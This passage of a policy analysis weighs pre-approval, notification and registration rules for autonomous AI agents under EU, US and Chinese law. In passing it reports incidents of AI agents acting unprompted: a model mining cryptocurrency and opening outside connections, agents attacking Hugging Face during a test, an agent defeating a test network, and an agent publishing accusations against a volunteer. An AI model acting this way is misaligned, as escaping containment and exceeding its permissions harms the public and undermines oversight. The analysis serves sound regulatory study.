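*Certified Safe*, a 2024 report by Cole Salvador on approval rules for the largest AI projects, proposes that a company should need approval before it begins large-scale training and again before it deploys the model. The regulator would keep monitoring the model after deployment. Salvador uses American regulation of medicines and aviation as precedents. The comparison is weaker for the training approval, because a drug company can analyse a substance before giving it to a patient, but nobody can examine a model before it is trained.

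A developer can still show before training how it intends to contain the model, including which computers the model will be able to reach, who will watch the network traffic and who has authority to stop the run. ROME's developers could not have shown in advance that the model would not mine cryptocurrency, but a reviewer could have questioned a plan that left the firewall alerts and the training records with people who did not compare them. OpenAI's September 2026 statement on safety cases before frontier training runs also concerns this stage. If only the company reviews a safety case, however, the people who want to start the run also decide whether the case is good enough.

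*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 Apollo Research report by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, argues for a check before companies use new AI systems internally. Companies may use their most capable systems long before the public can, often to speed up their own research. An undetected problem in one system could then affect the systems the company builds next, and outsiders might not know the first system exists. The report recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal use and control who may use a system and for what.

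The incidents of 2026 support requiring approval for internal systems as well as released ones. An approval requirement that applied only at release would not have stopped OpenAI's long-running model, which only staff could use, or the main model in the attack on Hugging Face, which was still internal. The FRONTIER Act could apply to such systems, but the Secretary would first have to learn of the danger, and OpenAI itself took nine days to connect the attack to its own agents.

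A regulator deciding whether to approve a system for internal use will want test results, but testing is already a kind of use. The Hugging Face attack took place during a test. For the approval requirement to help, somebody would have to approve the test conditions beforehand, and the developer could include them in the plan it submits before training. The early review would then cover containment and the later ones behaviour.

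Approval is simplest to require at release, because the model is finished, its developer knows which tools it will come with, and a refusal does not interrupt research. But a review at release cannot cover what users change afterwards, such as the instructions and settings that MJ Rathbun's operator chose.

Each additional gate also takes time. Three reviews of a month each would add three months to a model's development, about as long as OpenAI took to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. Regulators could limit the delay by reserving the early gates for systems that would be hard to contain and reviewing ordinary updates only before release.

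### Expertise, cost and foreign competition

Critics doubt that officials could judge a safety case, since AI companies employ many of the people who understand these systems and pay them far more than a government does. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make the problem worse by giving the Department of Energy 90 days to start a demanding programme with no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News points out. Anthropic's draft would rely on independent evaluators who register with the Commerce Department. Companies could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, CNA reports. Using outside evaluators would bring in expertise, but those who want to be hired again may still hesitate to report problems.

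The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence that governments can do this work, because it built the test that revealed GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. But its July incident shows that a public body with real expertise can still fail to contain the agents it tests.

Approval might also protect large companies from competition, because small companies would find it harder to pay for the lawyers and tests. This effect depends on the threshold. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the rate assumed earlier for one chip, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million hours of chip time, which costs about $139 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A $5 million safety case would add less than 4%. At Sanders and Casar's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, training would cost about $14 million and the same safety case would add 36%. A high threshold therefore protects small companies,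 but it also exempts systems like ROME.

Large companies may gain more from influencing the rules than from being able to afford compliance. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley rejects any role for AI companies in writing their own regulations. Anthropic's draft somewhat supports his position. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would also override certain state laws, although Anthropic wrote in June that states should keep their full powers unless there is a strong federal law.

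Strict American rules could send risky work to countries with weaker ones. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would apply to anyone who releases a covered system for use in American interstate or foreign commerce, so a company that moved its laboratory abroad would still be covered if it sold to Americans. But the bill could not prevent a foreign company from training a model for other markets, or Americans from downloading one whose files were public. For this reason, Sanders and Casar would make international agreements and export controls part of American policy. Their approach depends on other governments agreeing, and on the United States controlling enough of the hardware to influence those that don't.

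### The risk of arbitrary refusals

A government that can keep a model off the market can also use that power against a company it dislikes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raises this objection in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. It worries that officials could censor companies whose models produce unwelcome content, and it accuses the White House of already applying its own evaluation framework unfairly. The concern is plausible. In 2026, according to CNA, the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon and later forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, though the suspension alone does not prove that the government acted unfairly.

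The Cato Institute wants a clear numerical threshold for intervention and a judge who must hear the government's case. Both would make abuse harder, but they would also confine the government to emergencies, since officials can rarely prove before release that a model poses an imminent risk to more than 50 people. Agents that steal code from another company or publish accusations against a volunteer would probably never meet that threshold. Under a pre-approval system, courts could instead protect companies by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and letting the developer appeal, though the developer would still have to wait during the appeal.

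### Immature evidence and the case for building capacity first

Such unstable test results also make it hard to set a standard. If a regulator had refused any model that attempted supply-chain attacks in more than 5% of simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra would have failed under the UK institute's original instructions and passed under the more explicit ones. A company could meet such a standard by influencing the wording of the test.

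Defenders of pre-approval can reply with the precautionary principle, which treats poor evidence as a reason to refuse approval. This reply is strongest for agents that could do irreversible harm. If regulators applied it to an assistant that sorts email, they would deprive people of a useful product because testing methods are generally weak.

Regulators can also require a safety case and judge whether its argument is sound, instead of setting a single pass mark. The email agent's argument was sound for money but not for messages. But flexible standards depend more on the reviewers' judgement, which makes the objections about expertise and arbitrary refusals more serious.

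For this reason, Congress might first pay for testers, secure computers and a system for collecting incident reports, then add licences once officials had learned which evidence was reliable. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process for testing models, according to Crowell & Moring. A July 2026 Warner bill covers models that perform well, or that someone could modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. This could include a small but dangerous agent that a compute threshold would miss.

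Hawley and Blumenthal's bill partly follows the same order. It requires testing, with no pass mark, and then a recommendation on licensing that draws on the results. If the department took the full 90 days to set up the programme, it would have 270 days to gather results before the recommendation was due. That is little time, given that the UK institute needed five months just to build the test network that GPT-6.2 Astra defeated.

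The argument for building capacity first is therefore stronger for everyday agents than for the most capable ones. Developers might release several generations of models while officials were still learning how to test them. Congress could reduce that risk by combining compulsory testing with an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act. The government could then stop a plainly dangerous system in the meantime without first approving every other system. It would need prompt incident reports to use that power in time, but the companies that must file them may be slow to notice what their agents are doing.

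## Notification and registration laws already in force

Congress has not passed any of these bills, but the EU's AI Act already imposes all three kinds of duty on companies that sell AI in the European Union. They may have to notify an authority, register a product or, in a few cases, get an outside body's approval. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages.

The Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built with it, such as an agent that has a scaffold, tools and a timer. Companies give notice of models and register systems, so the maker of an agent may have to do one, both or neither.

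### Notifying the Commission of a powerful model

The Act's strictest rules for models apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

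The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the procedure for models that enter by the first route:

1. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, notifies the Commission without delay. The deadline is two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it.
2. The provider may attach arguments that this particular model is an exception and presents no systemic risk.
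3. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, it rejects them and the model stays in the category.
4. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the category and keeps it up to date.

If a provider keeps quiet, the Commission can designate the model as soon as it finds out.

The notification deadline can fall before training ends. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a copy of one of the Act's explanatory notes, points out that developers plan training and allocate computing resources well in advance. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Together they reach the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days. If the company planned a 58-day run from the start, it knew it would cross the threshold, so its two weeks to notify began before training did. If it planned a 25-day run and decided on day 20 to double the length, its two weeks began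 on day 20.

The company can keep training because Article 52 does not require it to wait for a reply. If its model is in the category, Article 55 adds further duties, including testing the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents, but none of these requires the Commission's consent.

The duty may also never apply to a model that a company builds only for its own researchers. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on general-purpose models that the rules cover providers that place such models on the EU market, wherever the providers are based. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one.

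### The small part that autonomy plays

When the Commission designates a model by the second route, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, these include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used in training, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. According to the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, they also include tests of the model's capabilities, covering how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its "level of autonomy and scalability", and the tools it has access to. The Commission also considers the model's effect on the EU market and its number of users.

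Autonomy is one consideration within one criterion, and the annex sets no level at which it becomes decisive. The Commission must also find that the model's capabilities or impact match those of models that qualify by the first route, which are among the most advanced. High autonomy could help a powerful model trained with slightly less than 10²⁵ FLOP to qualify. It would probably not be enough for ROME, which was much less capable than those models.

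The Commission can change both the criteria and the threshold without a new law, by adopting a delegated act. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. A later Commission could therefore give autonomy more weight fairly quickly.

### Registering and assessing high-risk systems

Under the EU AI Act, the rules for an AI system depend mainly on its purpose. A system is high-risk if it is used for a task listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or identifying people from their faces. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment.

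*Article 49* of the EU AI Act requires providers to register themselves and their high-risk systems listed in Annex III in an EU database before putting the systems on the market. Providers must also register a system if they conclude that it is exempt because it poses no significant risk, despite having a use listed in Annex III. Authorities can then see which providers have claimed this exemption and check their claims. Public authorities must also register their use of high-risk systems, but private companies that only use such systems do not have to.

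The public cannot see all of this information. Police, migration and border-control systems go into a closed section of the database, and member states keep their own registers for systems that help to run critical infrastructure. A provider must register a system to sell it lawfully, but filing the required information is enough, and Article 49 does not give anyone the power to refuse an entry.

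Conformity assessment is more demanding. It checks whether a system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management and human oversight. For most Annex III systems, the provider does the check itself. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, notes that biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that can need an outside assessor. Some products need an outside assessor under their own safety laws.

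| Duty | What the company does | Does it need anyone's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification of a model | Tells the Commission within two weeks | No |
| Registration of a high-risk system | Files an entry before sale | No |
| Internal conformity assessment | Checks its own system before sale | No |
| Outside conformity assessment | Submits the system to an independent body before sale | Yes |

Only the last row describes a pre-approval requirement, and it depends on what the system does or the product it belongs to, not on whether the system acts unprompted. A face-recognition system that runs only when an officer starts it may need an outside assessment, while an agent that exchanges messages with strangers unprompted may need none.

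The omnibus also gave the AI Office, a regulator within the Commission, responsibility for outside assessments of certain systems, including those whose provider also developed the underlying model. The Commission will delegate the work to independent assessors, and the provider will pay them. The Office can inspect premises, order access to a system, and withdraw a system from the market even where the Act did not require approval before release.

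### The postponed dates

The European Union's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components in products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Read literally, the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, so it does not delay registration and conformity assessment, which are in Section 5. This probably makes little practical difference, because the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in Section 1, and a provider cannot be sure that it has anything to register until those rules apply.

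For systems that reach the market before the new dates, the Act will apply only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A company that begins selling a hiring agent in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private employers for years without registering it.

For agents, much depends on what counts as a significant change. A developer who replaces the underlying model every few months would struggle to argue that the design has stayed the same. But the developer changes nothing when a customer sets a timer for the agent to rank applicants every night.

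### Agents built on someone else's model

The EU AI Act does not define an AI agent, but the European Commission considers agents covered, according to the law firm ECIJA's note *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026). Agents typically combine at least one general-purpose model with an interface, which makes them AI systems. Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification also deal with agentic systems.

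The omnibus lists "Agentic AI" among the codes that assessors use to describe which technologies they are competent to assess. The code puts no duty on anyone who builds an agent.

In the night-time email example, a small company has built an agent on a large developer's model. The developer must notify the Commission if training the model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The small company has nothing to register, because answering suppliers is not a use listed in Annex III. If a recruitment firm uses the same agent to rank job applicants, the agent becomes high-risk, whether it starts by itself or a recruiter starts it.

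In that case the recruitment firm has changed the agent's purpose, so the Act treats the firm as the provider of a new high-risk system. The original maker must then supply technical documentation, access for testing, and information about the agent's known limitations and the ways it fails. This duty does not apply if the maker has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the maker's terms could therefore leave the firm responsible for an agent whose weaknesses it has no right to learn about.

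*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge about an AI system is divided, so that nobody has all of it. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how people will use it. The companies that adapt the model for particular uses are often smaller and less technically able. Users know their own purposes but may not know how the system tends to fail.

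Reed and colleagues also distinguish between goal autonomy, which they think only the user has, and solution autonomy, which the user gives to the agent by letting it choose the means. Regulation generally assumes that whoever carries out an activity can foresee and control its risks. An agent that chooses its own means makes both harder, which is a good reason to put some duties on the developer. The AI Act does this through its rules for models, but a notification filed during training cannot describe a scaffold that another company will write two years later.

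### New York, California and China

American registration is newer. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) found it striking that the United States had no register specifically for AI, although it registers cars, pesticides and medical devices. The closest federal equivalent was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to tell the government when they trained a model above a certain size. The Trump administration revoked it in January 2025.

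New York's RAISE Act requires developers to register from November 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The final version is aimed at companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The register would list companies rather than individual agents.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same two thresholds for its heaviest duties. It creates no register, but large developers must publish their safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. The last duty covers models that the EU's rules may miss. As signed, the law does not require a company to get consent or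 hire an outside auditor.

On 16 November 2026, California also sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A judgment could show developers what level of care the law requires, but only for agents whose developer the state can identify.

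China has required filings for longer. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require a company to file details with the authorities within ten working days of starting a service, so the filing is a notification. Its 2023 rules on generative AI add a security assessment. Both sets of duties apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people.

Hadfield describes a 2024 Chinese draft standard, linked to model licensing, that would require models to correctly answer a set percentage of questions from a standard bank. This is closer to pre-approval than anything in the two American state laws. A question bank can be used to measure what a chatbot tells people, but no one could have used it to predict that ROME would open a connection to an outside computer.

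President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

### Registering a developer, a model or an agent

A register of developers is the easiest to run, because there are few companies and they already have legal addresses. After an incident, officials would know whom to call at OpenAI. But the register would not have helped Scott Shambaugh find the person behind MJ Rathbun, since that person had not developed a model.

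In 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a register of AI models. They set the first threshold just above GPT-4, then the largest model available, because governments could not see what companies were building beyond that point. They did so without claiming that danger began there. Developers would confidentially disclose a model's size, its training data, the tests they had run and what they knew about its abilities and risks, but the model would not have to pass any test.

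The proposal would be stronger than an ordinary disclosure rule because commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, just as employers check that a job applicant may work in the country. If officials suspended a registration, buyers would have to stop using the model, perhaps from the next request if their software checked the registration each time.

That switch would be crude for agents, because suspending the model behind one badly behaved agent would also cut off every shop and hospital that used the same model. Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so the agent might have kept running even if one of them had been suspended. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model and runs it internally should also have to check the register.

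Her second proposal is to register agents so that other people can find out whom to sue, whereas the register of models is meant to inform the government. She compares agents to companies, which must record an address where a court can deliver legal papers. A supplier who received a false order from an agent could look up the person or business responsible without working out who had typed the instructions.

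Hadfield thinks the law may eventually let agents own property, make contracts and be sued in their own names. Agents would then need assets or insurance. If an uninsured agent with $1,000 ordered $50,000 of unwanted stock, the supplier could recover at most $1,000 from it, and the person who set it running might owe nothing.

Blycha and colleagues propose a more technical register. They argue that current software can confirm that an agent exists and has permission to use a tool, but not who is legally responsible for it. Each AI system's entry would tie it to an identified person or organisation and come with a machine-readable legal document. Software would check the agent's actions against this document as they happened. For example, the entry for a shop's agent might name the shop's owner and limit orders to $200, so the software would block an order for $300. The agent would also lose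 its authority if the owner lost theirs.

The scheme could do more about unrequested actions than an ordinary register, because it could stop an action as well as identify who is accountable for it. But Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation as an open question and participants outside the framework as a limitation. Companies also can't register agents they don't know about, and Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations already have staff using agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge.

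Any register of agents must also define what counts as one agent. Suppose 1,000 shops install the email agent. If only the product were registered, a supplier could not use the register to find out which shop had written. Registering every half-hourly wake-up would produce about 17.5 million entries a year, nearly all of them useless within minutes. The installation is the most sensible unit, because it lasts and has an identifiable owner. It is less clear what should happen when an installed agent recruits others, as agents did on OpenAI's message board. The simplest rule would be to make the owner responsible for all of them under the original entry.

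Such a register would work best for commercial transactions, where a bank or supplier has a reason to refuse an unregistered agent because it might not get paid. The maintainers of matplotlib were not buying or selling anything. A website that required agents to register would first have to distinguish them from people, and an anonymous operator could post the agent's work through an ordinary account.

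### What compute and revenue thresholds miss

Compute thresholds are popular because a company can calculate before training whether it will cross one, and an authority can check that calculation against records of chips and electricity. They identify the most capable models reasonably well, but they are of little use for predicting what a system will do without being prompted.

ROME is the clearest case because its training probably fell well below both the European and American thresholds. Alibaba's revenue alone would not have triggered the heaviest duties under the American laws, which apply only to companies that exceed both the training and revenue thresholds.

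Revenue thresholds also leave gaps. A $500 million threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance, but a laboratory with a billion dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell would also fall below it. Neither kind of threshold applies to someone who adds a scaffold to a finished model. Rathbun's operator, for example, did not train a model and, as far as anyone knows, earned no money from the agent.

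A lower compute threshold would cover more systems like ROME. The table shows how low the threshold would have to be, again assuming that a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2 an hour.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Cost of a training run that reaches it | Would it cover ROME? |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | $139 million | No |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | No, unless reinforcement learning took far more computation than everything else |
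| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | Probably not |
| 10²³ | $139,000 | Yes, if the original model's training counts and used at least 5 trillion tokens |
| 10²² | $14,000 | Yes, on the team's additional training alone |

At the bottom of the table, the law would cover a university group with a modest grant and developers of models that translate speech or sort photographs, unless it exempted narrow systems. Most of their models would never take any action.

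The burden of a lower threshold depends on what the law requires developers to do. Suppose the lower threshold covered 2,000 more models a year, and 20 of them later drove agents that took serious unrequested actions. All the figures in this example are invented. If notification cost each developer $2,000, the total would be $4 million, or $200,000 for each of those 20 models. Officials spending two hours on each form would need 4,000 hours, which is two or three people's work for a year. If every developer instead had to produce a $5 million safety case, the total would be $10 billion, and most small developers would give up. At 500 hours per review, the authority would need nearly 600 reviewers.

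A low threshold is therefore manageable for notification but very burdensome for pre-approval. But officials could not tell from the forms which 20 models to worry about. ROME's team could not have declared the mining because they didn't expect it. The forms would be useful mainly after an incident, when officials could use them to find and warn other developers who had built on the same model or used the same training method.

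Even a compute threshold of zero would not reveal an agent built from a registered model. To cover such agents, lawmakers would need a trigger based on what an agent can access or how long it runs without approval, which would be hard to define. A fixed compute threshold will also cover less over time if training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years. It would be just as able to act unprompted, but its developer would no longer have to notify anyone on the basis of training compute.
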